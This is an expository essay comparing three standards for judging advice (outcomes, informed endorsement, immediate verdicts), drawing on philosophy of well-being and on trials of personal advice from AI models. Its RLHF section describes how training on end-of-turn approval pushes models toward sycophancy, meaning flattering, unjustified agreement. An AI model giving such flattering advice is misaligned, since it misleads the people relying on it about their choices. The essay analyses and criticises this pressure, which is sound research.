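# What makes advice good: its outcomes, the advisee's informed endorsement, or the advisee's immediate verdict

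## Three ways to judge a piece of advice

Advice is help with a decision that the person receiving it, the advisee, makes and then lives with. For example, a doctor might recommend an operation, a friend might say to leave a job, or a chatbot might suggest what to do with an inheritance.

People judge advice by how things turn out, by what the advisee would think of it with better information and time to reflect, or by what the advisee thinks of it on the spot. Often the three judgements agree. A cook who hears that the oven runs hot is pleased at once, would still be pleased on reflection, and burns fewer cakes. The judgements disagree when helpful advice is unwelcome, or when foolish advice turns out well by luck. Philosophers, doctors and financial advisers have long had to decide which judgement counts. Developers of AI models now face the same choice, because they train their models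 on somebody's judgement of which answers are good.

### What an adviser does

Habgood-Coote (2024) argues in *Thinking Together* that advising is a way of thinking together. During the conversation, adviser and advisee treat the advisee's problem as if it belonged to both of them. But the problem itself does not change, the reasons that bear on it remain the advisee's, and the advisee is still responsible for settling it. Habgood-Coote rejects both the view of some philosophers that advising is like commanding, only milder ("water your seedlings"), and the view of others that it is a kind of assertion ("watering helps them root"). Habgood-Coote also rejects the picture these views share, in which an ignorant advisee defers to a wise adviser.

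One of Habgood-Coote's examples shows where advising stops. Tariq asks Hannah how to train for a marathon, and he adopts the plan she draws up. Then she starts phoning early in the morning to get him out of bed, dropping off meals and booking his physiotherapy. This may help him run faster, but Hannah has moved from advising to carrying out a joint plan, and Tariq may tell her to stop.

Advice also differs from an order in what can count against it. Thomas Hobbes said the reason to follow counsel lies in the thing advised, while the reason to obey a command lies in the commander's will. Habgood-Coote illustrates the difference with a parent who sets a teenager a curfew and advises against drinking more than two beers. The teenager can ask what would be so bad about a third beer, and if the parent loses that argument, the parent should withdraw the advice. The curfew would still apply even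 if the parent lost an argument about it. The case for a piece of advice therefore depends on facts that held before anyone gave it, which is why it makes sense to ask whether the advice was good.

It is less clear whose values settle the matter. Habgood-Coote starts from the advisee's desires and goals, though the adviser may try to change them. Andreou (2006) argues in *Standards, Advice, and Practical Reason* that a sincere adviser cannot set aside their own standards in favour of competing ones. If so, every sincere recommendation reflects some of the adviser's values, and an advisee has good reason to look for them.

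Archard (2021), in *Philosophical Advice*, separates faults in how someone gives advice from faults in what they advise. An accountant might explain a pension correctly but with contempt, or charmingly recommend a fraud. Archard also holds that advising by definition aims to get the advisee to accept what the adviser proposes. This is hard to reconcile with another of Habgood-Coote's cases, in which Fred is wondering whether to move away from his partner, and his friend Alex only asks him questions. Alex proposes nothing for Fred to accept, yet Habgood-Coote counts this as advising, and as a valuable kind, because it leaves the choice fully with Fred.

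Kim (2025), in *How to Guide with Words*, takes the emphasis on deliberation further and argues that advice is good when it enters the advisee's deliberation and guides the decision, whatever the result. This is a sensible test of the advising but an inadequate test of what the adviser recommends, because a recommendation can guide someone's deliberation and still lead to disaster. Kim in effect accepts this by saying that advice that passes the test is good on its face, and becomes actually good if following it benefits the advisee. That leaves open what counts as a benefit to the advisee, and the three standards give competing answers.

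### Outcomes, endorsement and verdicts

Under the *outcome standard*, advice is good to the extent that following it makes the advisee's life go better than it otherwise would have. Advice to do what the advisee was going to do anyway makes no such difference, however well things go afterwards.

Advice can be judged by its *realised outcome*, which is what in fact happened, or by its *expected outcome*, which is the average of what could have happened, weighted by how probable each possibility was given what was known at the time. If a doctor prescribes a drug that helps 99 patients in 100 and badly harms the other one, the advice to the harmed patient may have been excellent by its expected outcome and terrible by its realised outcome. The philosopher Marina Sbisà, whose account Kim examines, counts advice as good when it is apt to help the advisee reach their goals. Her test concerns what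 advice tends to do, so it is closer to the expected outcome than to the realised one. It also measures success against the advisee's own goals, so it has something in common with the next standard, the advisee's informed endorsement.

*Informed endorsement* is the approval the advisee would give if they knew the relevant facts and were able to reflect. This approval is hypothetical, so the advisee may never express it. Advice to have an operation may be good in this sense even if the patient dies in surgery, as long as the patient would have chosen the operation knowing the risks.

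*Retrospective endorsement* is approval that the advisee actually gives after living with the decision. *Constructive Alignment* (2026), a paper on how people's preferences change as they use AI systems, turns this idea into a formal condition, which a course of events meets if the person still supports it under the preferences they hold at a chosen later date. The result can depend on the date, since someone may resent a piece of advice after a month and be grateful for it after ten years. Kim describes a case in which the advisee changes her mind about advice she did not follow. She asks a friend whether to report a colleague's misconduct, hears that she should, and thinks the advice is bad because following it would endanger her career. She stays silent, watches the harm spread, and comes to think the advice was good.

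Actual and hypothetical approval can differ in everyday cases too. The philosopher Patrick Fleming ties the quality of advice to the judgements an advisee would consistently make about it over the rest of their life. Sneddon (2023), in *A Theory of Advice*, objects with the example of a beginner who gets a tip about how to grip a tennis racket, then never plays or thinks about tennis again. The tip could still be very good, though the beginner never goes on to judge it. The objection weakens the view that approval must depend on a whole life. It does much less to weaken the simpler idea that the beginner would approve of the tip if told how grips work.

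The *immediate verdict* is the advisee's judgement of the advice when it is given, such as a satisfaction score, a thumbs-up or a "thanks, that helps". It is the easiest of the three to collect and the only one available before the advice has had any consequences. It also tends to mix manner with substance, since a single score can reflect warmth, clarity, sound judgement or flattery. A longer questionnaire can measure these separately. Kumar, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *When AI Gives Advice*, had teachers, coaches, counsellors and others with experience of advising rate replies to people struggling with self-discipline. The raters scored separately whether a reply was likely to work, whether it was supportive, and whether it seemed more intent on pleasing than on objective guidance. However, they were third parties whose own lives would not be affected by the advice.

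### Ana and the bakery

Ana has savings and wants to open a bakery. The bakery will succeed only if enough people nearby want what she bakes, and the chance of that is 30% on current evidence.

Adviser A tells Ana to open the bakery now. If it succeeds, she ends up 100,000 better off than if she had left her savings alone, and if it fails, she ends up 60,000 worse off. Adviser B tells her to run a market stall first, which will show whether there is demand. If there is, she opens the bakery and ends up 90,000 better off, less than under A because the stall takes time and money. If there isn't, she drops the plan and has lost 5,000. Ana finds A inspiring and B a bit deflating, so she rates A higher.

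| In thousands | Adviser A: open now | Adviser B: test a stall first |
|---|---|---|
| Demand exists (30%) | +100 | +90 |
| No demand (70%) | −60 | −5 |
| Expected outcome | −12 | +23.5 |
| Ana's immediate verdict | 5 out of 5 | 3 out of 5 |

A's expected outcome is 0.3 × 100 − 0.7 × 60 = −12, so on money alone Ana would do better to leave her savings in the bank. B's is 0.3 × 90 − 0.7 × 5 = 23.5. The gap of 35.5 is the value of finding out first whether people want the bread. The stall saves her 55 if they don't, which is likely, and costs her 10 if they do. The ranking doesn't depend on the chance of success being exactly 30%, since opening at once is better only when that chance is above about 85%.

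If Ana had already decided to open, A's advice would change nothing and be worth nothing, while B's would be worth the full 35,500 in expectation, because it would steer her away from an expected loss. She would then be giving A five stars for agreeing with her.

Realised outcomes sometimes give a different ranking. In the 30% of cases where demand exists, the client who followed A ends up 10,000 richer than the client who followed B. Anyone who looked only at their bank accounts would conclude that A was the better adviser. Thinking better of A's judgement for that reason is outcome bias, which is rating the same decision as better or worse because of a result that chance determined.

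Informed endorsement can favor either A or B on the same facts, depending on what Ana values. Suppose she has the whole table and a quiet month to think. If she wants the bakery as a way to make money, she endorses B. But suppose that having run her own bakery, even one that closes, is worth V thousand to her apart from the money. She is certain to get this value under A, but under B she gets it only if the stall goes well, which has a 30% chance. A is then worth V − 12 and B is worth 0.3V + 23.5, so A is worth more once V exceeds about 51. If she would give up more than 51,000 to have had her own shop, she can endorse A without being mistaken about the odds. If she would lie awake over a loss of 60,000, she endorses B more firmly than the arithmetic requires.

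Informed endorsement also depends on which facts count as "informed". If Ana may know whether the demand exists, her endorsement only repeats the result. On money alone, she endorses A if there are customers and neither adviser if there are none. Informed endorsement differs from hindsight only if it is limited to facts somebody could have known at the time of the advice.

Whatever happens, she might or might not endorse the advice in retrospect. If she loses 60,000, she might say that she is glad she tried, or that A should have stopped her. If she closes the stall after a month, she might feel relieved, or wonder for years whether a proper shop would have drawn a crowd.

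### From ratings to a model's behaviour

A human adviser can ignore a five-star rating, but a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, can be trained on people's ratings. The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. People look at two replies to the same request and say which is better. Developers favour such comparisons because raw scores are inconsistent (*Deep Learning for Physicists*, 2026), though *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) lists single ratings, full rankings and written corrections among the alternatives. The comparisons are used to train a second model, the reward model, to score replies so that the scores predict which one people would prefer. In a common version, the predicted chance that a rater prefers one reply to another is 1/(1 + e^−d), where d is the difference between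 their scores. If 88 in 100 raters prefer "open now" to "test a stall first", the reward model learns to score it about two points higher. The language model then generates replies to many requests, and training shifts it towards replies that score well, usually with a penalty that keeps it from drifting too far from where it started (*Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2026). The score, called the *reward signal*, stands in for human judgement on millions of replies that no person reads.

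That procedure takes no account of Ana's savings. If people like her supply the comparisons at the end of the conversation, training favours A's style of advice, and the model will offer it to the next person in a similar position. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) write in *Position* that today's usual objective defines success as whatever the user endorses at the end of the turn. They want developers to offer a mode that also rewards later results, such as less regret and steady progress towards a person's goals. Developers seldom see these later results, which helps explain why quick approval dominates. Relying on quick approval also creates pressure towards sycophancy, meaning agreement or praise that the facts do not justify, given in order to please.

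A developer who could follow a thousand Anas and reward the average change in their savings would push the model towards B. One who rewarded informed endorsement would need a model that found out which Ana it was talking to before recommending anything. Even the wording of the question can change which advice raters prefer. In a second experiment, Kumar and colleagues compared human-written and AI-written replies after an AI model had revised them. Raters put revised human replies first when choosing the best overall, but put revised replies from OpenAI's GPT-4o first when judging long-term benefit. The raters were guessing about the long term, since nobody followed up with the people who had asked for help.

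## The case for judging advice by its outcomes

People usually ask for advice because they want something to go better, such as a sore knee, a marriage or their retirement savings. Supporters of the outcome standard say we should therefore judge advice by whether it helps achieve that. Suppose a doctor tells a patient that a lump is nothing to worry about, when any careful doctor would have seen that it was a tumour. The patient may leave delighted, but the advice failed at what she came for. Her delight makes matters worse, because it gives her no reason to ask anybody else.

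Anderson and colleagues make the same point with advisers people trust over many years. A good parent doesn't give a child sweets whenever the child asks, a trained therapist doesn't accept every story a client tells, and a good mentor doesn't praise every idea. These advisers earn trust by being willing to say unwelcome things for the other person's benefit.

Judging advice by its outcomes also catches failures that can't be seen in the advice itself. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* describes an experiment in which people in the UK decided what to do about a medical scenario as if it had come up at home. Some used a chatbot and others used any source they liked. Working alone, the chatbots named relevant conditions in 94.9% of cases. People using the chatbots named them in fewer than 34.5%, and did no better than the people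 using other sources. The researchers partly blamed poor communication between person and chatbot. The models are now old and the percentages may have changed, but grading only the models' own answers would have missed the problem.

The principle is easy to accept when "better" is left vague. Anyone applying it has to decide what makes a life better, what to compare it with, how long to wait before judging, and whether other people's lives count.

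### Better in what way

Suppose Ana opens her bakery and it breaks even. She gets up at three every morning and is more tired and a little less cheerful than she was in her old job. But she has the shop she has wanted since she was twenty, and has become a very good baker. Did the advice to open it make her life better?

Hedonists, who measure how well a life goes by its pleasure and pain, would say that the advice did Ana slight harm. Others, who hold that a life goes better the more the person gets what they want, would say it helped. A third group believes that some things, such as knowledge, friendship and achievement, are good for people whether or not they want or enjoy them. They would count Ana's skill in favour of the advice, but if she had lost her friends because of her early nights, they would count that against it.

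Each theory has a well-known weakness. Thomson (1999), in *Goodness and Advice*, repeats the old objection to hedonism that a man's pleasure in someone else's pain hardly seems a good event. Hedonists can reply that the pleasure is good for him and bad in other respects. Theories based on wants have trouble with mistakes, since a person who wants a drink without knowing it is poisoned does not benefit from getting it. The usual fix is to count only what the person would want if informed, which brings the outcome standard close to informed endorsement. A list of objective goods avoids both problems, but someone has to decide what belongs on it, and an advisee who rejects the list may call the result paternalism.

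Thomson doubts that "better" has a meaning of its own for these theories to explain. She argues that whatever is good is good in some way. A fountain pen is good for writing with, chocolate tastes good, and St Francis was a morally good man, but it makes no sense to ask whether St Francis was better than chocolate. When someone asks whether an event was good, Thomson thinks we should ask what they mean, for example whether it was good for a particular person.

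Thomson argues against consequentialism, the view that people ought to do whatever makes the world go best. That view requires events to be good or bad outright, and she thinks no event is. The outcome standard requires only that advice can be good for the advisee, and Thomson accepts that people can often find out whether something is good for a person. If Alfred has a sore throat, hot lemonade would probably be good for him, because it would probably make him feel better, but it might be bad for him if he also has an ulcer. Thomson also distinguishes being good from being liked, using the example of strawberry Kool-Aid, which she says sells very well but doesn't taste good.

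Her argument does count against combining all of an advisee's results into one unexplained score. A job abroad might be good for someone's career and bad for their marriage. Thomson allows that in a choice between careers, people may be unable to weigh the considerations at all. An adviser still has to recommend something. Anyone who judges that recommendation by its outcome therefore has to say how much each effect counts, as Ana does if she says how much having had her own shop was worth to her. Two judges who skip this step can agree on every fact about her life and still disagree about whether the advice was good.

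### Compared with what, by when and for whom

Thomson describes acting as making the world go in a way that it otherwise would not. The outcome standard judges advice by the same kind of difference, but nobody can observe both the life an advisee leads and the one they would have led without the advice. Before-and-after comparisons are unreliable because people tend to seek advice at a low point, and many low points pass on their own. If chance decides who gets the advice, researchers can compare two groups that would have fared about equally well without it. This shows the average benefit, but not what would have happened to any one person.

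The result also depends on what the comparison group does. For someone who consults a chatbot, the alternative may be a web search, a friend or nothing. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, randomly assigned 625 active ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either fourteen days or one. The fourteen-day group became less lonely than the one-day group and spent more time with people in person. The difference in loneliness remained two weeks after they resumed using AI. Some of them described asking other people for help with tasks they would otherwise have given to an assistant. Most participants used AI mainly for productivity, so the study did not test personal advice. But it suggests that even a good answer from a chatbot can have an easily overlooked drawback, because it may replace a conversation with a friend.

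When outcomes are measured can matter as much as what they are compared with. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), Kirk, Davidson and colleagues compared AI that tries to build a relationship with its user to AI that avoids one. People felt more positive after talking to the relationship-seeking AI, by about 2.5 percentage points, but this advantage faded over repeated conversations, and their longer-term psychological and social health did not improve. Someone judging by the first conversation alone would therefore prefer the relationship-seeking AI, although a later assessment would find no benefit.

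The results of financial advice can take a lifetime to appear, so Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026) simulated them in *AI Financial Advice*. They had ordinary adults write their own requests for advice on spending and investing, gave the requests to AI models, and simulated the lives of people who followed the answers. MIT Sloan reports that 1,000 adults wrote prompts and that the simulated lives ran from age 22 to 89. The researchers judged the advice against a model of how incomes, jobs, investments and taxes usually develop. A simulation can repeat the same life many times, so the judgment need not depend on one lucky year in the stock market. However, its designers must decide in advance what counts as a good financial life, and an advisee with other priorities might disagree.

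Other people's interests complicate the standard further. Suppose a lawyer shows a client how to hide money from a spouse during a divorce, and the plan works. If only the client's life counts, this was excellent advice. Adding up everyone's gains and losses doesn't reliably solve the problem. Thomson objects that I would then have to impose a small loss on you whenever I would gain more than you lose, and she thinks my larger gain is no reason at all to do it.

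It seems better to separate how much advice benefits the advisee from whether the adviser may give it, considering the harm to others. The lawyer's advice was good for the client but wrong to give. Anderson and colleagues take a similar approach to AI, proposing limits on harm to other people alongside the aim of benefiting the user. *Tailored to you* (2026), a study of personalised AI, gives evidence of this risk, citing experiments by Cheng and colleagues in which sycophantic advice weakened people's intentions to help others.

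### The proposal for a well-being mode

Anderson and colleagues want providers to offer a widely available but optional mode, trained and tested for long-term well-being. It would serve people who want help with relationships, habits, moral questions and hard decisions. For coding, summaries and looking things up, the authors consider immediate preference a reasonable target.

In this mode, the user would choose the model's role. A "concierge" does what the user asks, a "collaborator" works through the problem with them, and a "coach" challenges them. A model that disagrees would have to explain why in terms of the evidence or the user's own goals, and the user could overrule it. These choices are meant to answer the charge of paternalism.

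They define long-horizon outcomes as effects that can appear days, weeks or longer after the conversation ends. Besides less regret and progress towards goals, they list better self-control, better relationships and more accurate beliefs. Long-term effects can build up from replies that are each harmless on their own. Someone who keeps asking why a romantic interest has gone quiet may hear each time that the other person is probably busy. Any one of these replies could be right, but weeks of them can delay an honest look at the situation.

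The authors choose not to commit to one philosophical theory of well-being. They use the term to mean how far an interaction supports a person's functioning and life over time, beyond improving their mood. An athlete may suffer in a training session that does her good, while someone who enjoys an evening of scrolling and snacks may know that it does them no good. This broad definition makes the proposal easy to agree with, but it doesn't settle conflicts between different aspects of well-being. Suppose a model helps a man see that he treated his brother badly. He now has more accurate beliefs, but he also feels more regret. The authors say that developers should make such trade-offs explicit, but they don't say which effect should count for more.

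Anderson and colleagues also consider the objection that long-term well-being is too hard to measure. Follow-up answers may be few, biased and specific to one kind of problem, and companies that want more of them might start to pry into people's lives. The researchers agree that measurement is difficult and propose collecting as little information as possible, from users who volunteer, some days or weeks after a conversation. Developers would first use the answers to evaluate models, and would train on them only after research had shown that they were valid. Established questionnaires, such as the Satisfaction with Life Scale, could supplement questions about the particular decision. Anderson and colleagues add that companies already train for substitutes such as engagement, which can also affect people's lives in the long run, and that nobody audits those effects.

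That last point is a good reply to anyone who thinks that leaving outcomes unmeasured is neutral, but it doesn't show that follow-up answers would be accurate enough to train on. Noise and bias are separate problems here. The effect of noise shrinks as more people answer. A developer needs about 16/0.1² = 1,600 people using each of two models to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of a tenth of a standard deviation, which is a small effect. A company with hundreds of millions of users can survey that many, and it can protect privacy by asking only a small sample.

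Bias doesn't shrink this way. If people whose lives went badly are less likely to reply, a million answers will be as misleading as a thousand. Asking only volunteers protects privacy but makes this problem worse, because volunteers may differ from everyone else. Developers can reduce the bias by randomly assigning volunteers to different models and working hard to reach all of them later, but the results will still describe only the kind of person who volunteers.

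### A trial of personal advice from AI

The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, led a trial that followed people up in this way. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) first reported results for 2,302 UK adults who talked to OpenAI's GPT-4o. According to *AIに人生相談した結果？* ("What happened when people asked AI for life advice?"), on the Japanese website ぱふぅ家のホームページ (2026), the paper's 26 August 2026 version covers 6,474 adults and adds Meta's Llama 3.3 70B and Google's Gemini 3 Pro.

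Participants first answered questionnaires about their mood, health and well-being, and chose health, careers or relationships as their topic. The researchers then randomly assigned them to one of nine groups for a 20-minute conversation with a model. In eight groups, the model advised them on a problem in their chosen area. These groups covered every combination of three settings: whether the model's instructions stressed safety, whether the instructions asked for concrete advice, and whether the model received the participant's personal details. The ninth group talked about a hobby or interest instead, which let the researchers separate the value of the advice from the pleasure of chatting with a model.

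Participants repeated the questionnaires right after the conversation and again two to three weeks later, when they also said whether they had followed the advice. The researchers paid them £18 an hour to come back, and in the first version about 95% did. A chatbot company that sent its users an unpaid survey could expect far fewer replies.

In the newest version, between 74.6% and 79.3% of people who had discussed a problem said they had followed the advice, compared with 55.4% of those who had discussed a hobby. People were most likely to follow advice about health and least likely to follow it about careers. Even when the problem was very serious, 64% said they had acted on the model's advice.

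山下 (Yamashita) (2026), in *AIに人生相談、約8割が言われた通り行動* ("About 80% did what AI told them"), reports that well-being rose in both groups just after the conversation but was lower among those who had discussed a problem. Two to three weeks later, both groups had returned to their starting levels and the difference between them had disappeared. The pattern was the same for all three models.

| | First version, November 2025 | Newest version, August 2026 |
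|---|---|---|
| Participants | 2,302 | 6,474 |
| Models | GPT-4o | GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 70B, Gemini 3 Pro |
| Followed advice on a problem | 75.6% | 74.6–79.3% |
| Followed advice on a hobby | 59.5% | 55.4% |
| Followed high-stakes advice | over 60% | over 65% |
| Model replies judged possibly harmful | 0.09% | 0.33% |
| Well-being just after, compared with hobby group | lower | lower |
| Well-being after 2–3 weeks, compared with hobby group | no clear difference | no clear difference |

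The main findings therefore held up with more people and more models, but two details changed. In the first version, the stakes made no clear difference to whether people followed the advice, while in the newest version people were slightly less likely to follow advice on weightier problems. The share of possibly harmful replies also rose, though it remained small. An automatic filter replaced these replies before participants saw them, so the trial can't show how safe the models would be without it.

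The first version also shows why asking only the people who took the advice would have been misleading. By the follow-up, their well-being had improved more than that of people who ignored it, and they scored the advice about one point higher on a five-point scale when asked whether it had made them feel better. But people who followed advice about their hobbies showed the same pattern, and their gain in well-being was, if anything, larger. Luettgau and colleagues suggest that people who are ready to change something in their lives may be more likely both to follow advice and to feel better later. They also raise the possibility that some participants reported what they thought the researchers expected.

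In the first version, the group with problems ended up 0.02 points below the hobby group on a combined well-being score (95% interval −0.07 to 0.04), which makes a large average advantage over a chat about hobbies very unlikely. People ignoring the advice can't explain this lack of benefit either. When three quarters of a group follow advice, a benefit confined to them still raises the group's average by three quarters of that benefit.

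The advice may still have been useful. The hobby group received advice too, and more than half of them followed it, so the trial compared two kinds of AI conversation rather than advice with no advice. An average effect of zero is also consistent with gains for some people and losses for others. The researchers looked for losses in the first version and found that about 6–8% of people in each group, including the hobby group, developed noticeably worse symptoms of depression or anxiety. But they relied mostly on questions about mood, symptoms, sleep and satisfaction. If someone had followed a model's advice to have a mole checked, and the doctor had found an early cancer, that person might have counted as a failure because they were more anxious three weeks later.

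Three weeks is also too soon to judge most career changes, and one conversation may have less effect than many. A trial of Flourish, an AI app built to support mental health, had a more favourable result after six weeks. Marginal Revolution's *An RCT on AI and mental health* (2025) quotes the abstract, which describes 486 students at three US institutions who received either the app or a place on a waiting list. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) reports that students with the app gained in positive feelings and resilience, but their negative feelings did not improve. The two trials are compatible, because Flourish was a purpose-built product that students could use repeatedly, and the students on the waiting list were given no AI conversation. Some of the measured benefit may have come from company or from expecting to feel better, and a comparison with hobby chats would largely have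 removed those effects from the result.

Anderson and colleagues cite the UK trial in support of their well-being mode. The trial supports their claim that people's readiness to follow advice is poor evidence that the advice helps them, but it doesn't show that a model trained for well-being would do better. Instructions to stress safety or to give concrete advice made no clear difference to participants' well-being in the first version. Access to personal details helped slightly, by 0.05 points at follow-up, but only compared with the other people who had discussed problems, not with the hobby group. To test the proposal, researchers would have to randomly assign people to the new mode or an ordinary model, let them use it for months, and check whether the problems they brought to it had improved.

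## The case for judging advice by what the advisee would endorse when informed

Suppose two patients have the same slipped disc. An operation would probably end the pain within weeks, at a small risk of nerve damage. Without it, the pain would probably fade over a year. One patient is a dancer whose season starts in two months. The other works at a desk, copes well on painkillers and dreads surgery. A sensible surgeon might recommend the operation to the dancer and waiting to the office worker. The medical forecast is the same for both, so the advice must differ because of how much each patient minds a year of pain and fears the risk.

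Anyone judging advice by outcomes needs weights like these. Supporters of informed endorsement say the weights should come from the advisee, though not from the advisee's first reaction. The dancer may arrive determined to refuse surgery because he believes it always ends careers. On this view, the surgeon's advice is good if the dancer would approve of it once he knew the relevant facts and had thought them through.

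### From what people want to what they would want if informed

Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, develops the idea in stages. People can want a drink because they don't know it is poisoned, so the first correction is to count only what they would want if they had full information about the thing and its effects. They must also be able to understand that information. Reading about two films doesn't tell them how each would affect them, so they need experience of the alternatives as well. They also need to reason competently from ends to means.

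Each addition removes a source of error but makes the informed person less like the actual advisee. Shemmer imagines a labourer with little schooling whose informed self has learned mathematics and discovered the joy of proving theorems. The informed self would love a hard problem to work on, but that is little evidence of what would be good for the labourer. *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, an essay on the discussion site LessWrong, gives a more everyday example. Someone who wants to see a film should look up when it starts, but their fully informed self already knows and so wouldn't want to look it up.

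The philosopher Peter Railton avoids this problem by asking the informed self a different question. In *Facts and Values* (1986), he identifies a person's good with "what he would want himself to want, or to pursue", if he looked at his present situation fully informed and without errors of reasoning. In *Moral Realism*, from the same year, Railton spells out the procedure:

1. Take an actual person, A.
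2. Imagine A with unlimited powers of thought and imagination, and with complete knowledge of A's own body, mind, history and surroundings. Call this person A+.
3. Ask what A+ would want A to seek, supposing that A+ were about to find himself in A's actual position.

A+ ranks A's options, possibly with ties. Advice is then good for A to the extent that it recommends what A+ ranks highly.

Railton's example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and homesick in a foreign country and craves a glass of milk. Lonnie doesn't realise that he is dehydrated and that milk would make him worse. Lonnie-Plus, a better-informed version of Lonnie, knows this. He also knows how unappealing Lonnie finds clear liquids and how Lonnie will feel if he stays dehydrated. Given all this, he would want Lonnie to choose the clear liquids.

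Railton says that facts about Lonnie's body, tastes and circumstances make the liquids good for him. The same facts explain why Lonnie-Plus would want him to drink them, but Lonnie-Plus's opinion doesn't make them good. Railton compares this to an ideally informed physicist estimating how likely a sample of uranium is to decay at a certain rate. The physics explains the estimate, not the other way round. So an adviser doesn't need to imagine Lonnie-Plus. A pharmacist who recognises that Lonnie is dehydrated and asks what he can bear to drink already knows most of what matters.

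Lonnie might also find the answer by accident. In Railton's story he drinks the milk, feels worse, and then buys 7-Up because the sign looks familiar. He feels better, and over several trips he comes to want clear drinks whenever he is ill. Railton thinks experience often brings people's wants closer to their interests in this way, though he admits that some people never notice their most basic interests. Trial and error works less well for decisions such as spinal surgery or emigration, which most people face once at most. In those cases an adviser can tell people what they have no chance to learn by repetition.

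### An adviser rather than an example

In the introduction to his essay collection *Ethics and the A Priori*, Smith distinguishes two ways of using an ideal self. In the *example model*, I have reason to do what my ideal self would want to do in his ideal circumstances. In the *advice model*, I have reason to do what he would want me to do in my actual, imperfect ones. Smith thinks the example model is implausible.

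The difference between what someone's ideal self would do and what it would advise matters most when the person has weaknesses. Suppose a man gave up gambling last month. With perfect self-control, he could meet his friends at a casino restaurant and enjoy the meal. But that ideal version of him, knowing how the evening would probably go for the actual man, would tell him to suggest somewhere else. Human advisers often reason this way, as when a physiotherapist prescribes exercises that suit the patient rather than the ones she would do herself.

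Johnson (1997), in *Reasons and Advice for the Practically Rational*, replies that the example model can easily handle Smith's criticisms. He also argues that the advice model loses the connection it was meant to explain, between having a reason to act and being moved to act on it if one is rational. Tubert defends the adviser in *Sound Advice and Internal Reasons*, arguing that its advice depends so heavily on the actual person's psychology that it can only give reasons connected with that person's motives. This dispute is about what reasons are, and we can use the advice model to judge a recommendation without settling it, because the advisee has to act with the abilities they have.

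Smith also believes that our idealised desires can justify something only if everyone's would converge, because otherwise they would be too arbitrary. He allows that they might not converge, in which case there would be no reasons of this kind. A surgeon advising the dancer and the office worker needs to know what each patient would endorse, which can differ between them, so she doesn't have to wait to find out whether everyone's idealised desires would converge.

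### Why informed wishes should count

Informed endorsement is an attractive standard because advice can fail it in two ways. The adviser may be wrong about the world, or right about the world but wrong about what the advisee cares about.

In *Internal and external reasons*, Bernard Williams gives the classic argument for including what the advisee cares about. He argues that a person has a reason to do something only if it connects with their existing motives, which broadly include loyalties, emotional reactions, long-term projects and concern for other people. The connection also can't depend on a false belief. In his example, a man who wants a gin and tonic picks up a bottle that he believes contains gin, but it contains petrol. He has no reason to mix it with tonic and drink it, although he thinks he does.

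Williams thinks people's motives can change as they deliberate. They may find easier ways to get what they want, fit several aims together, or decide which of two conflicting aims matters more. Someone who imagines an option in more detail may stop wanting it or start wanting something new. Other people can help with this, so his view allows for much advice that the advisee didn't expect and at first disliked.

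Information and reflection may not bring a person to endorse a piece of advice, as Williams illustrates with a story by Henry James. Owen Wingrave's family insist that he join the army because all his male ancestors were soldiers, but Owen hates everything about military life. If no amount of information or reflection would change this, Williams thinks the family can say that things would be better if he enlisted, but that they are bluffing if they call him irrational. By the standard of informed endorsement, theirs is bad advice for Owen, even if following it might help the family's reputation.

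A harder case is someone who refuses medicine they need and says convincingly that they don't care about their health. Williams notes that we usually suspect such people of wanting, at some level, to be well. But he concludes that if they really don't, and no mistake or failure of reflection explains it, they have no reason to take the medicine. Railton accepts a similar result. He allows that some people may be made so that they need unattractive things to flourish, and he would rather call those things ugly or immoral than deny that they are good for those people. Connie Rosati has offered five arguments for the view that what benefits a person depends on what they can care about, but Sarch (2010) argues that none of them succeeds.

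The philosopher David Enoch raises a different worry. He asks why we should correct a person's wants at all if those wants determine what is good for them. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, explains the challenge with a watch. We clean a watch and replace its battery because the time doesn't depend on what the watch shows. If the time were whatever the watch showed, there would be nothing to repair. So people who correct our wants seem to assume that what is good for us is already settled, and that our wants only help to detect it.

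Sobel replies that the correction is meant to show people what they are choosing. A woman who longs to marry her school sweetheart, not knowing that they are incompatible, wants the marriage she imagines rather than the one she would get. He compares the correction to a careful ice cream tasting. The organisers vary the order of the flavours and have people cleanse their palates between them, so that a lingering taste such as toothpaste doesn't spoil a flavour. They can do this without any view about which flavour someone ought to prefer.

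This is a good answer to Enoch, and it suggests which information matters. An adviser should correct whatever gives the advisee a false picture of the options, but that doesn't require the advisee to know everything.

### No one can try every life

The full-information version requires complete information, and critics doubt that anyone could have it. In *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994), Sobel argued that some experiences rule out others. He later gave the example of first kisses. To compare all your possible first kisses, you would have to know what each would be like. But after the first few, you could no longer experience one as a person who had never kissed anybody.

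Perhaps the ideal adviser could live one life, forget it, live the next, and remember them all at the end. *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV* summarises Sobel's doubts about this. Remembering a life from a very different point of view may be nothing like living it, and the process might drive the adviser mad. Even a sane adviser, after experiencing perfection, might see an ordinary life the way we might see our own after a severe brain injury, and conclude that the actual person would be better off dead. Sobel also points out that a person's outlook changes with age, so the informed version of someone at 30 may disagree with the informed version at 60, and it isn't clear which should decide.

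Norlin (1995), in a review of Rosati's 1995 paper, explains her objection about character by contrasting flavours of ice cream with ways of living. Choosing peach over licorice doesn't change your tastes, but choosing between a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of stubborn insensitivity determines what you will be able to notice and feel. An adviser who could fully appreciate both lives would have to be so changeable that no stable personality remained to prefer one of them.

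Norlin thinks Rosati shows that such an adviser is very hard to imagine, but not impossible. *Against utilitarianism*, a LessWrong essay that reconstructs Sobel's argument, questions the argument's assumption that the ideal judge must never make a mistake. If the judge may sometimes err, incomplete experience doesn't disqualify the judge. A commenter on the essay adds that a good theory doesn't need to rank every pair of lives, just as a good definition of baldness doesn't need to classify every head. If some well-informed versions of you would choose one life and some the other, perhaps neither is better for you.

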